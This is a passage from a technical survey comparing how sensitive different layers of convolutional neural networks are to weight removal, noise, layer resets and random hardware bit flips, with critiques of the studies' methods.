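The bounds in the previous section are the same for every layer when the relative damage is the same. Researchers can test this by damaging a fixed share of one layer and leaving the rest of the network intact. The first convolutional layer is fragile in nearly all such experiments. The ranking of the other layers depends on the skip connections, the difficulty of the task and the training method.

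### Removing weights and filters from AlexNet

Cheney and colleagues set randomly chosen weights to zero in one layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring ones. The intact network scored 0.791, and guessing would score 0.005. The table shows the results with half of a layer's weights removed, and the average accuracy lost per thousand weights, calculated from the published layer sizes.

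| Convolutional layer | Weights | Top-5 accuracy with half removed | Points lost per 1,000 weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,848 | 0.269 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 307,200 | 0.607 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 884,736 | at least 0.708 | at most 0.02 |
| 4 | 663,552 | at least 0.708 | at most 0.03 |
| 5 | 442,368 | at least 0.708 | at most 0.04 |

Zeroing a random half of a layer's weights changes its weight vector by about 71% of the vector's length, regardless of the layer's size. Doing this to the first layer reduced the network's accuracy more than six times as much as doing it to the third. Per weight removed, the first layer's effect was at least 160 times as large. The third layer has 25 times as many weights as the first, which explains part of that factor but not the remaining sixfold difference.

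Accuracy fell almost linearly as weights were removed from the first layer. In the later convolutional layers, removing weights had little effect until a large share was gone, and then accuracy dropped steeply. Removing 30% of the first layer's weights lowered accuracy more than removing 70% from the third, fourth or fifth.

Cheney and colleagues then removed whole filters by zeroing all the weights that lead into a feature map. This was nearly always worse than deleting the same number of scattered weights. A filter that has lost half its weights may still respond to roughly the right pattern, whereas a missing filter contributes nothing. Removing 30% of the first layer's 96 filters (about 29) eliminated over 70% of the network's accuracy, and removing half eliminated over 95%.

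In AlexNet's later convolutional layers, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of filters removed. In the first layer, the earliest removals caused most of the loss, and further removals had little effect. Cheney and colleagues infer that first-layer filters depend on one another, so that some provide little useful information to later layers once others are removed. This suggests that AlexNet has few spare copies of its early filters, a possibility the previous section left open.

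The first two fully connected layers were the most robust. Removing up to 80% of the weights in either one reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Cheney and colleagues attribute this to dropout, which AlexNet's designers used in only these two layers. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. The robustness of these two layers is therefore weak evidence about late layers in general, and a network trained without dropout might not share it.

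Three to five runs per setting may be too few when random fault patterns differ a lot in their effects. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* cites Cheney and colleagues for the claim that early layers are more fragile, but its own experiments zeroed weights across a whole three-layer network. With 40% of the weights zeroed, the unpruned network's accuracy averaged 70% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 31 points. Those runs also differed in their starting weights, so the fault pattern may not account for all of the spread. The large gaps in the AlexNet results would probably remain with more runs, but the order of the third, fourth and fifth layers might change.

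### Noise in AlexNet, VGG-16 and a CIFAR-10 network

In their third experiment, Cheney and colleagues kept every weight and added random noise, scaled to the spread of the layer's weights. When the noise equalled that spread, the random part of each weight was typically as large as the learned part. Even so, the network lost no more than 6% of its accuracy when the noise was in any layer after the second convolutional layer. Noise in earlier layers generally caused larger losses, although the fourth and fifth convolutional layers did not follow this pattern.

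The number of terms in each sum may help explain how a layer tolerates so much noise. A filter in AlexNet's first layer adds up 363 products, one in the third layer 2,304, and a unit in the first fully connected layer 9,216. Independent errors partly cancel in a long sum, while the terms the filter has learned to combine reinforce one another. Cheney and colleagues offer the related explanation that later layers receive many overlapping features and can do without some of them, while the first layer receives only pixels.

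Cheney and colleagues repeated the noise test on VGG-16, a 16-layer network, and found the same general trend with one clear exception. Noise in the second convolutional layer, block1_conv2, reduced the network's accuracy by only 3.56% when it equaled the spread of the layer's weights and by 15.3% at twice that level. The layer was therefore about as sturdy as those in the second half of the network, where losses stayed below 5.03% and 23.9% at the same noise levels. The number of inputs per filter could explain why this layer is sturdier than the first, since its filters have 576 and the first layer's have 27. It can't explain why the layer is sturdier than the next one, whose filters also have 576. Cheney and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it.

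Raghu and colleagues supported their theory with the noise experiment mentioned in the previous section. They trained a convolutional network to high accuracy on CIFAR-10, then added noise to one layer at a time. Noise of magnitude 0.25 lowered accuracy by about 0.7 when added to the first layer, but by only about 0.02 when added to the fifth. They saw the same pattern with many scales of initial weights.

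The description gives only a "magnitude" for the noise and mentions no scaling to the layer, so it is unclear how much noise each layer received relative to its weights. If the noise was absolute, the comparison probably favoured the first layer, because standard initialisation gives larger weights to filters with fewer inputs. The weights of a filter with 27 inputs start with a spread of about 0.27, and those of a filter with 576 inputs start with about 0.06. Noise of 0.25 would be slightly below the first spread and over four times the second. A loss of 0.02 under such heavy noise would be surprising, given that late layers in VGG-16 lost up to 24% at twice their spread, so the noise may have been scaled. Either way, the order of the layers is usable evidence, but the size of the gap can't be compared with the AlexNet results.

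Raghu and colleagues also trained single layers instead of damaging them. They froze a small fully connected network at its random starting weights, except for one hidden layer, which they trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. Accuracy was higher when the trained layer was earlier in the network. Layer size can't explain this, because they compared only the second hidden layer and later ones, which all had the same number of weights. The result shows that early weights have more influence over what the network computes, at least when all the other weights are random.

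They attribute both results to the number of layers after the altered one. Cheney and colleagues considered the same explanation for AlexNet and judged it insufficient. If each later layer made an error worse, the third layer should be clearly more fragile than the fourth, and the fourth more than the fifth, but the losses from altering these layers level off.

More recent evidence for amplification comes from adding noise to activations rather than parameters. Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, added noise to the outputs of one hidden layer at a time in small, fully connected digit classifiers, and found that noise in earlier hidden layers did more harm. They attribute this to the later weight matrices, each of which multiplies the variance of the noise by 13 to 24 in a network with three hidden layers. These factors overstate the growth,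 because the networks' sigmoid activation function has a slope of at most a quarter and so divides the variance of small noise by at least 16. That leaves little or no growth from one hidden layer to the next, so the weight statistics alone don't settle why noise in earlier layers did more harm.

### Resetting trained layers

Noise and removal leave part of a layer's learned values in place. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, discarded all of them. They saved a network's random initial weights, trained the network, and then replaced one layer's weights in one of two ways. Re-initialisation restores the layer's saved weights, while re-randomisation draws new ones from the same distribution. They did not retrain the network afterwards, so the other layers could not adapt to the change.

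Zhang and colleagues call a layer critical if resetting it makes the network much worse, often no better than guessing, and ambient if the drop in performance is negligible. (They call ambient layers "robust" in the 2022 journal version.) They set no numerical threshold because the two groups were so far apart in their results that they didn't need one.

In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, re-randomising any layer reduced accuracy to guessing. Re-initialisation, which restores a layer's starting weights, did so only for the first layer, and the network worked almost as well when any other layer was reset. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) repeated the test on 100 copies of a similar six-layer network with an accuracy of 96.8%. Re-initialisation lowered accuracy by an average of 39.9 points for the first layer, 6.3 for the second,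 between 1.4 and 1.9 for the third to fifth, and 7.0 for the last. Re-randomising any layer lowered it by about 87 points, to the level of guessing, so those results can't be used to rank the layers by sensitivity.

Resetting an ambient layer to its original random weights is nearly harmless, but giving it new random weights is ruinous, because the rest of the network learned to work with the original ones. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested this by drawing new random weights but giving each one the sign it had before training. Accuracy was higher than with entirely new weights, which suggests that the starting signs already determine much of what such a layer does. The weights of a layer that is ambient under re-initialisation therefore do matter, but training did not need to change them much.

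The ranking of layers can reverse when training starts from pretrained weights. *What is being transferred in transfer learning* used a related measure of how critical each part of a network is, and found that in networks first trained on another task, the later layers tolerated less change than the early ones. This is probably because the early layers already held general features such as edge detectors, so training them further mattered little. The result doesn't mean that corrupting the early layers would be harmless.

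Zhang and colleagues found more critical layers in VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 than in the fully connected networks, but these were again at the input end, and the late layers were ambient. This agrees with the removal and noise experiments, although the method is quite different. They also checked whether the critical layers were the ones that training had moved furthest from their starting weights. They found no obvious relation in the fully connected network. In VGG-16, the average distance followed the pattern of critical layers, but the largest change to any single weight did not.

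### Skip connections and harder tasks

In ResNets, by contrast, critical layers were spread through the whole network. A ResNet consists of several stages, each a series of blocks, and between stages the feature maps halve in width and height while their number doubles. Zhang and colleagues found that the first block of each stage was usually critical and the remaining blocks often were not. Each stage therefore resembled a small VGG network, with its critical layers at the start.

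The skip connections may explain this. Each block adds its own contribution F(x) to its unchanged input x, so if F(x) is small compared with x, replacing F with a random function changes the sum only a little. For example, if F(x) is 0.3 times as long as x, replacing it with an unrelated vector of the same length shifts the output by about 0.42 times the length of x.

The first block of a stage can't add its input x unchanged, because its output has a different shape. Its skip path needs a convolution to convert x, and resetting the block resets that convolution's weights too. The next block then receives no intact copy of the input, as happens when the stem is damaged.

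The skip connections also explain why many residual blocks survived re-randomisation, while no layer of the fully connected network did. The classifier of a ResNet, which has no skip path, survived re-initialisation on CIFAR-10 but not re-randomisation. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) adds evidence from ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10. The loss rose only gently around the trained weights of convolutional layers inside a residual block, and these layers already had some resilience to bit errors.

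How many blocks a network can spare depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues reset the blocks other than the first in each stage, one at a time, and averaged the resulting error rates:

| Network | Task | Error rate, intact | Average error rate, one block re-initialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 9.8% |
| ResNet152 | CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% |
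| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% |

For both networks, the average loss from a reset was larger on ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10. The deeper network lost less on both tasks, presumably because each of its many blocks contributes less to the result. In small networks such as ResNet18, many blocks that were ambient on CIFAR-10 became critical on ImageNet. Task and size also affected fully connected networks, which tolerated resets better when they were wider and less well on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Measurements on an easy dataset may therefore understate how sensitive the later layers would be in practice.

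A network can do without any one of several blocks but still need some of them. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the ambient blocks of a 152-layer ResNet together, it performed badly. Resetting a chosen subset, such as every other block, did much less harm, even though it covered about half the layers. Faults that hit many layers at once may therefore do more damage than the single-layer results suggest.

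The main experiments left out batch normalisation and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) because both affect how the weights move during training. This made the networks less accurate than usual. With both included, the error rate of ResNet50 on ImageNet fell from 34.8% to 25.0%, and the layer patterns were still clear.

### Repetitions with other training methods

Zhang and colleagues varied the design and the task but trained all their networks in much the same way. Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) instead varied the training method in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*. They collected fifty ResNet-50 networks with identical topology, all trained on ImageNet, and re-randomised individual layers instead of whole blocks. They measured how far each network's class probabilities moved, on a scale from 0% to 100%, so their score also includes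 changes from one wrong class to another.

The stem and the classifier were critical in all fifty networks. The first convolution in each stage was critical in most of them, with more exceptions in later stages, and the convolution on the skip path was often critical too. This agrees well with the earlier results. But Gavrikov and colleagues found no layer that was non-critical in every network. One 3 × 3 convolution late in the third stage had an average criticality of 36% across the fifty networks, but 95% in one trained with PixMix, which blends training images with abstract pictures.

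Modern training recipes, which combine longer schedules with many small refinements, made the early blocks more critical and the deeper ones less so. Three of the four self-supervised methods, which learn features from images without labels, had a similar effect. Adversarial training, which uses images deliberately altered to mislead the network, made layers in the first two stages more critical as the alterations grew stronger, and barely affected the fourth stage. The paper's abstract describes adversarial training as having the opposite effect to modern recipes, but the results contradict this for the early layers and offer it little support for the deeper ones. Individual scores are uncertain because each rests on three random draws, and a few layers had standard errors of up to 45%. Even so, two networks with the same topology can clearly differ in which of their middle layers are critical.

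Mason-Williams and colleagues ran the most recent repetition while testing whether statistics of a layer's weights can indicate how well the layer has learned. They re-randomised each layer of a ResNet34 ten times. The intact network classified 73.3% of ImageNet images correctly.

| Re-randomised layer in ResNet34 | Average accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Stem | 0.4% |
| First convolution in a block | 2.5% |
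| Second convolution in a block | 36.4% |
| Convolution on a skip path | 15.8% |
| Classifier | 0.1% |

The stem and the classifier again proved indispensable. The loss inside the blocks is much larger than expected from Zhang and colleagues' results. Skip connections can't explain why randomising the first convolution does so much more damage than randomising the second, because both lie on the same branch and the block's input x bypasses both. The trained second convolution may amplify the meaningless features it receives from a randomised first one, whereas the output of a randomised second convolution goes straight into the sum. The stored batch-normalisation values may also fit the new weights badly. Mason-Williams and colleagues do not test either explanation.

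The repetitions mostly used ResNets, a design from 2015. Gavrikov and colleagues leave ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, to future work. The closest evidence from a newer design comes from a vision transformer in the study by Mason-Williams and colleagues. Transformers are not convolutional networks, but this one applies a single convolution to the input image. Re-randomising either that convolution or the classifier reduced accuracy from 79.1% to 0.1%. Re-randomising most of the layers between them, which have skip connections around them, reduced accuracy far less.

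### From whole layers to single faults

These experiments show which layers hold information that the network can't do without, but they use far more damage than a soft error causes. Deleting half the weights in AlexNet's first layer changes the weight vector as much as flipping the signs of an eighth of the layer's weights (4,356). Adding noise with the same spread as the layer's weights changes it as much as flipping a quarter of the signs. If the nearly linear loss of accuracy as weights are deleted from that layer holds down to a single deletion, deleting one weight changes the result for about three images in 100,000.

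A layer can be critical as a whole even if most of its individual weights are not. The classifier is the clearest example, because replacing all its weights reduces a ResNet's accuracy to chance, but each weight contributes to only one class. When Cheney and colleagues removed output units from AlexNet's last layer, accuracy fell in exact proportion to the number of classes removed.

A residual block that survives a complete reset can still be vulnerable to bit flips. A reset gives the block random weights of ordinary size, similar to those at the start of training, whereas a flip in the top exponent bit can produce a vastly larger weight. If the resulting activations get through the block, the addition at its end combines them with the intact copy of the block's input, x, which they swamp. One such flip can therefore do more harm than replacing every weight in the block, and only experiments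 that flip actual bits can measure how often this happens.

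## Random bit flips injected into stored weights

In 2026, Debnath and colleagues produced the most recent layer ranking based on bit flips, which they used to decide which of two chips should run each layer. They tested five networks, one layer at a time, with 50 trials per layer. In each trial they picked 1% of the layer's values at random, flipped one bit in each, and ran the network on the same 512 ImageNet photographs. The values were 16-bit fixed-point numbers, which work like the 8-bit integers described earlier but have 256 times as many levels.

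| Network | Accuracy without faults | Most sensitive layers | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.1% | Second convolution; stem | 57.85; 36.35 |
| SqueezeNet | 67.4% | Stem; two layers of the module after it | 31.53; 24.05; 19.01 |
| ResNet18 | 85.2% | Stem; first convolution of the first block; first convolution of the second block | 39.25; 15.89; 12.70 |
| VGG16 | 87.9% | Classifier; second convolution | 18.25; 15.14 |
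| MobileNetV2 | 84.4% | Pointwise convolutions in blocks 2, 7 and 14 | 20.37; 18.36; 17.63 |

The stem ranks first in ResNet18 and SqueezeNet and second in AlexNet. In ResNet18, 1% of the stem is only 94 weights. The layers ranked second and third in that network are each the first convolution of a block. This fits the finding by Mason-Williams and colleagues that randomising a block's first convolution did far more damage than randomising its second.

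VGG16's classifier has 4,096 weights for each of 1,000 classes. A single fault there changes the score of one class, but corrupting 1% of the weights affects about 41 per class, which makes all the scores unreliable. AlexNet's classifier has the same shape and may be just as fragile, since the AlexNet list stops at 36 points and so doesn't rule this out. The main difference may be that VGG16 has no early layer as fragile as AlexNet's.

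The result for VGG16's second convolution is surprising because the layer was unusually robust when Cheney and colleagues added noise to its weights. Cheney and colleagues changed every weight slightly, while Debnath and colleagues changed a few weights, some of them by a lot, and also tested activations. It is unclear which of these differences matters.

MobileNetV2's sensitive layers are spread through the network. A pointwise convolution has 1 × 1 filters, so it mixes the feature maps at each position without combining neighbouring pixels. If the numbering starts at one, blocks 2, 7 and 14 each start a group, where the maps shrink and the block has no skip connection. Zhang and colleagues found the first block of each ResNet stage critical, possibly for the same reason. Debnath and colleagues conclude only that sensitivity depends on more than depth, but the missing skip connections would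 explain why a layer late in the network ranks so high.

### What the scores average together

Each score averages over faults in both the layer's weights and its activations, so it does not measure weight damage alone. It also averages over seven fault modes. Four of these are flips in the lowest four bits, the higher-order bits, the sign bit and any bit. The paper calls the other three burst, structured and targeted, but does not define them.

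For AlexNet's second convolution, the overall average loss of 57.85 points still sets a minimum for the average loss from weight faults. Flips in the lowest bits are almost harmless, so at most six of the seven modes can eliminate the network's 77 points of accuracy, and the average loss from weight faults cannot exceed 66 points. The same limit applies to activation faults, so each type must reduce accuracy by at least 50 points on average to produce the overall figure. The calculation gives no useful limit for ResNet18's stem, where almost all of the 39.25-point loss could come from either weights or activations.

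The size of the scores also needs caution, and the order of layers within a network is more reliable. When Debnath and colleagues injected faults throughout ResNet18 at ten times the rate, random flips cost it at most 21 points and sign flips at most 27, both less than the 39 points for the stem alone. MobileNetV2 has the same inconsistency. The paper does not discuss the discrepancy. Perhaps the three undefined modes cause most of the damage in the layer scores, or perhaps the whole-network test exposed fewer values than its stated rate implies.

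### Opposite results on LeNet

Studies disagree most sharply about which layers are more vulnerable in LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits from 1998. In *The Impact of Faults on DNNs* (2021), Malekzadeh, Rohbani and colleagues flipped 1, 10 or 20 random bits in one layer at a time and found the convolutional layers more vulnerable than the fully connected ones. They also describe an earlier experiment from *A Reliability Study on CNNs for Critical Embedded Systems* (2018), in which Neggaz and colleagues found flips far more destructive in LeNet's fully connected layers.

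Neggaz and colleagues attributed their result to masking. Errors in the fully connected layers go directly to the output, while a max-pooling layer follows each convolution and can discard abnormal values. But max pooling removes only abnormally low values and passes on high ones.

Malekzadeh and colleagues tested the effect of pooling by flipping 20 exponent bits in each convolutional layer. Accuracy collapsed in fewer trials with average pooling than with max pooling, but it still collapsed in some. Replacing ReLU with a sigmoid, which keeps every activation between 0 and 1, worked better but lowered accuracy by about 1%. Max pooling therefore seems to give little protection against the worst floating-point faults, although it may mask milder ones.

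The most recent LeNet experiment, in *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, agrees with the results of Neggaz and colleagues. Its network stored weights as 16-bit fixed-point numbers, and every bit was equally likely to flip. At one flip per 10,000 bits, median accuracy was 98.9% with faults in the convolutional layers and 22.3% with faults in the fully connected layers.

However, the two groups of layers did not receive the same number of flips. The two convolutional layers have 640 weights, or 10,240 bits, so they receive one flip on average at this rate. The three fully connected layers have 80,040 weights and receive 128 flips on average. At ten times the rate, the convolutional layers receive about ten flips, and median accuracy falls to 57.3%. Ten flips in the convolutional layers therefore lower accuracy by about 42 points, while 128 flips in the fully connected layers lower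 it by 77. The loss per flip is roughly 4 points in the convolutional layers and 0.6 in the fully connected layers, which reverses the ranking.

The per-flip figures are rough, because the losses from several flips are not additive. The sampling method probably makes the convolutional layers look sturdier than they are, because it records bad outcomes too rarely. When a trial gives a lower accuracy than the one before, the method keeps it only with a probability equal to the ratio of the two accuracies, and otherwise records the earlier value again.

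Ruospo, Bosio and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability depending on their Data Representation*, flipped one bit at a time, so no layer was tested with more simultaneous errors than another. After each flip, they ran 2,023 images and restored the bit. They did this over 9,000 times in each layer of their 32-bit network. They called a fault unsafe if it changed the top prediction or moved the network's confidence in it by more than 5%. Flips in the convolutional layers were about twice as likely to be unsafe as flips in the fully connected layers.

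The networks in these experiments share a name but differ greatly in size:

| Experiment | Convolutional weights | Fully connected weights | Dose | More harmful location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruospo and colleagues | 53,600 | 3,221,504 | One flip | Convolutional layers |
| Malekzadeh and colleagues | 25,500 | 106,920 | 1, 10 or 20 flips | Convolutional layers |
| *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* | 640 | 80,040 | Same rate for every bit | Fully connected layers |

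Convolutional layers appear more vulnerable when each layer receives the same number of flips, whereas fully connected layers appear more vulnerable when each bit has the same chance of flipping. This difference in method accounts for most of the disagreement, but layers can differ in vulnerability even when both the number and rate of flips are similar. In the network used by Malekzadeh and colleagues, the first convolutional layer has 500 weights and the last fully connected layer has 840, so the same number of flips is nearly the same rate in both. The convolutional layer was still more vulnerable. Malekzadeh and colleagues suggest that its errors spread further because more layers follow. Weight reuse could also contribute.

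### Exposure in larger networks

Layer sizes differ far more in AlexNet than in LeNet. The version with 64 filters in its first layer has 23,232 weights there and 37,748,736 in the first fully connected layer. Suppose the weights are 32-bit numbers and each bit has a one-in-ten-million chance of flipping:

- The first convolutional layer has 23,232 × 32 = 743,424 bits and expects about 0.07 flips.
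- The first fully connected layer has 37,748,736 × 32 = 1,207,959,552 bits and expects about 121 flips.

In 93% of trials, the first convolutional layer has no flips. It receives a flip in a top exponent bit about once in 430 trials, while the fully connected layer receives nearly four per trial. Even if every such flip in the convolutional layer reduced accuracy from 77% to chance, the average loss would be under 0.2 points. At this flip rate, the fully connected layer will look fragile unless the network masks nearly all of that layer's large errors, but this does not show that one of its bits matters more than one in the first layer.

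If a small layer ranks high when all layers are corrupted at the same rate, it must be very sensitive per bit. In the test by Debnath and colleagues, 1% of AlexNet's second convolution is 3,072 weights, and corrupting them causes a drop of at least 50 points by the calculation above. The stem's sensitivity per bit is less certain. It ranks above the first fully connected layer with 232 corrupted weights to that layer's 377,487, but the score also includes activation faults, and the stem produces 193,600 activations per image to the other layer's 4,096.

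Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019), in *FT-ClipAct*, plotted accuracy against fault rate for the first and fifth convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer of an AlexNet adapted to CIFAR-10. Accuracy stayed near normal up to a certain fault rate, which differed by layer, and then dropped steeply. They attribute the differences to the number of parameters in each layer and the number of layers after it. Both varied between the tested layers, so the effect of each can't be separated.

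Hoang and colleagues also injected faults into the whole network before adding activation limits to protect it. With one flip expected per 20 million bits, the least accurate of 50 runs scored 13.7%, against 72.8% for the intact network. A chance flip of a critical bit can ruin a network's accuracy at fault rates that are harmless in most runs, so a comparison of layers at a low rate can depend on a few unlucky trials.

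*Ares* (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) summarised the curve for each layer, or for each block of neighbouring layers in the deeper networks, by the highest bit error rate at which the network lost no accuracy. In a 12-layer VGG-style network for CIFAR-10, the largest difference in this rate was a factor of 2,781, between one block of convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer. The fully connected layer was almost certainly the more tolerant. Its rate also differed by up to five orders of magnitude from that of a convolutional block in VGG16, the most fragile network when all the networks used the same number format.

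This equal-rate test did not make the fully connected layer look worse, because that layer was not large. The network's fully connected layers have about 270,000 weights in total, and its convolutional layers have 7.6 million. The convolutional block therefore receives more flips at the same rate, but the totals differ only by a factor of 28, far below 2,781, so much of the difference must have another cause.

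Activations in ResNet50 and VGG16 tolerated up to 50 times the error rate that weights did. Reagen and colleagues suggest this is because weights are reused, so a faulty filter weight enters far more calculations than a faulty activation. They do not explain the gap between the convolutional block and the fully connected layer, but weight reuse could explain part of it. This reasoning also means that weights and activations should have separate rankings, which the averages by Debnath and colleagues do not provide.

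The fault rate a layer can tolerate depends on how large an increase in error the user accepts. Reagen and colleagues also marked the rates at which faults in each layer raised the error by 1%, 5% and 10%. These rates are furthest apart in VGG16's blocks and closest together in ResNet50's. If one block's error starts rising at a lower fault rate but climbs slowly, that block can still tolerate more faults before reaching a 10% increase than a block whose error rises abruptly. The ranking of two layers may therefore change with the accepted increase.

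Reagen and colleagues checked their simulator against a real chip whose weight memory they ran at reduced voltage. The simulated and measured errors of a small fully connected network differed by 12% on average. This supports modeling low-voltage faults as random, independent flips, although the test did not include a convolutional network.

### When the bit matters more than the layer

In 32-bit floating point, the position of the flipped bit matters more than the layer. Malekzadeh and colleagues flipped each of the 32 bits of a LeNet weight, one at a time. Flipping the top exponent bit reduced accuracy from 99% to about 10%, which is no better than guessing. Flipping sign or fraction bits had almost no effect, whichever layer the weight was in. In Ruospo and colleagues' floating-point experiments, every unsafe fault was in an exponent bit.

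Ruospo and colleagues then repeated the test with five fixed-point formats. Each format has a sign bit, some bits for the whole-number part of the weight and some for the fraction. The table shows each layer's rate of unsafe faults relative to the first layer's rate in floating point, which is set to 1.

| Number format | Whole-number bits | First convolution | Second convolution | Large fully connected layer | Last fully connected layer |
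|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 32-bit fixed point | 15 | 11.8 | 11.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 18-bit fixed point | 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| 16-bit fixed point | 7 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 10-bit fixed point | 1 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.16 |
| 6-bit fixed point | 1 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

In every fixed-point format, the first layer has the highest rate of unsafe flips or ties for it. Changing only the format can change that layer's rate by a factor of almost 150. A flip in the last layer of the 16-bit network is about 48 times as likely to be unsafe as one in the first layer of the 18-bit network. In the 18-bit and 10-bit formats, the last layer nearly ties with the first, which doesn't fit a simple rule about depth.

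The whole-number bits explain most of the difference between formats. The trained weights lie between −0.6 and 0.6, so these bits add nothing useful to the stored values, but flipping one can do severe damage. Flipping the highest whole-number bit changes a weight by 16,384 in the 32-bit format, by 64 in the 16-bit format, and by only 1 in the other three formats. In the 32-bit format, nearly half of all random flips hit a whole-number bit.

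Reagen and colleagues found the same effect with equal bit error rates. A fully connected digit classifier tolerated ten times the error rate when they cut its weights from three whole-number bits to two and from 13 fraction bits to six. They attribute this to the smaller range of possible values and consider the removed fraction bits less important. Of their six networks, only ResNet50 needed three whole-number bits to keep its accuracy, so the safest format can differ between networks.

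A single bit flip can be more dangerous in a shorter number format. In the results of Ruospo and colleagues, the first layer's rate of unsafe faults is 6.4 times as high in the 6-bit format as in the 18-bit one, because fewer of the bits are harmless. But 6-bit weights take up a third of the memory, so at the same bit error rate they receive a third as many flips, which reduces the difference to about twofold. Rounding the weights to 6 bits also lowered accuracy by almost three points before any fault occurred.

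In fixed-point formats, the step size can also change how layers rank in sensitivity. If all layers share one step size, flipping the top bit changes every weight by the same absolute amount, which does more relative damage in layers with small weights, such as AlexNet's first fully connected layer. Scaling the step to each layer's weights removes most of this difference. The ranking by Debnath and colleagues is hard to compare with others partly because they do not report their step sizes.

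In their whole-network tests, flips in the lowest four bits left the five networks' average accuracy at 80.4%, the same as without faults, even with 10% of values affected. Sign-bit flips reduced it to 46.4%. The most harmful bits differed between networks. AlexNet kept 40.6% accuracy after flips in the higher-order bits but only 5.9% after sign-bit flips, while SqueezeNet did worse with higher-order flips (18.1%) than with sign-bit flips (35.5%). These figures are from tests that assigned layers to chips without taking faults into account.

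In networks with one-bit weights, bit position does not affect the comparison between layers, because each weight is +1 or −1 and every flip reverses its sign. Khoshavi, Sargolzaei and colleagues tested one-bit and two-bit versions of a nine-layer network on a reprogrammable chip in *Entropy-Based Modeling for Estimating Soft Errors Impact on Binarized Neural Network Inference* (2020). They injected the same number of faults into each layer, as single flips or eight-bit bursts, while the network classified CIFAR-10 images. The first layers were more sensitive than the last, and they singled out the first five.

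The evidence for an effect of depth is weaker than this summary suggests. In the regression by Khoshavi and colleagues, layer number had no significant effect on accuracy by itself, only in combination with the number and type of faults. The equal fault counts also put the small first layers at a disadvantage. Average losses were small, but some fault patterns did much more damage. In one case, 100 eight-bit bursts spread across the one-bit network reduced its accuracy by 19.25%.

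### Sample sizes and test images

Malekzadeh and colleagues ranked LeNet's layers using 100 trials per layer. With one flip per trial, only about three of the 100 trials hit the top exponent bit. With 20 flips, about 47% of trials hit it at least once, so the 20-flip rankings are much more reliable. The group also ran 2,000 single-flip trials on the first and last layers.

A larger sample can still miss a small layer. In 2023, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, examined a formula that many experimenters use to choose the number of injections:

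n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

N is the number of possible faults, e is the error margin, t depends on the confidence level, and p is the probability that a fault causes a failure. For ResNet-20, a small network with about 268,000 weights, a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence requires 16,625 injections. This is enough to estimate the failure rate of the whole network well, but if the injections are spread evenly over the network's bits, only 27 fall in the stem, which has 432 weights.

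The stem's sample of 27 injections is too small because the sample-size formula assumes that every fault is equally likely to cause a failure. The experiment fixed each chosen bit at 0 or 1. In trained 32-bit weights, the top exponent bit is normally 0, so only fixing it at 1 does serious harm. That is one of the 64 possible faults in each weight, so 27 injections would include an average of 0.4 such faults. Applying the formula to each layer separately gives the stem 10,389 injections, enough to compare it with other layers.

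Ruospo and colleagues recommend sampling each bit position within each layer separately, because p is roughly constant only within such a group. With p set to 0.5 throughout, this takes 4.9 million injections. They reduced the number to 207,837 by setting p lower for bits whose flips barely change the weights. To check the method, they injected all 17 million possible single faults, which took about 37 days.

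The choice of summary statistic matters when a few faults cause most of the damage. In a LeNet tested by Reagen and colleagues, 100 fault patterns at the same bit error rate gave a mean error of 12.2% but a median of 6.8%. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* reports medians, which can remain near the fault-free accuracy even if a sizeable minority of trials fail completely. These medians are especially likely to understate the damage to the convolutional layers, which have one expected flip per trial at the lowest rate.

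Test images can change the result as well. *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) revisits experiments that the group first published in 2019. With only 37 images for LeNet, unsafe faults were about 50% more common in the convolutional layers than in the fully connected ones. In the 2020 test, which used 2,023 images, they were about twice as common. In Tiny YOLO, which locates and labels objects in photographs, only the first layer was noticeably more vulnerable.

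One of the seven photographs in the Tiny YOLO test produced far more unsafe faults than the rest. It showed several horses, and the faulty network detected a single sheep. Faults in the first layer were unsafe about 10% more often for this image. Ruospo and colleagues conclude that every network needs its own analysis, and that even updating its weights could change the result.

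## Faults in intermediate results, in simulators and on physical chips

A chip running a network holds the input image, partial sums and activations as well as the weights. Faults in the partial sums and activations can produce a different ranking of layers by sensitivity than faults in the weights, since the layers with the fewest weights often do much of the computing.

### Why the rankings can differ

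In VGG16, the first fully connected layer has about 59,000 times as many weights as the first convolution, but the first convolution produces 784 times as many output values.

| Layer in VGG16 | Weights | Output values per image | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1,728 | 3,211,264 | 87 million |
| Second convolution | 36,864 | 3,211,264 | 1,850 million |
| First fully connected layer | 102,760,448 | 4,096 | 103 million |
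| Classifier | 4,096,000 | 1,000 | 4 million |

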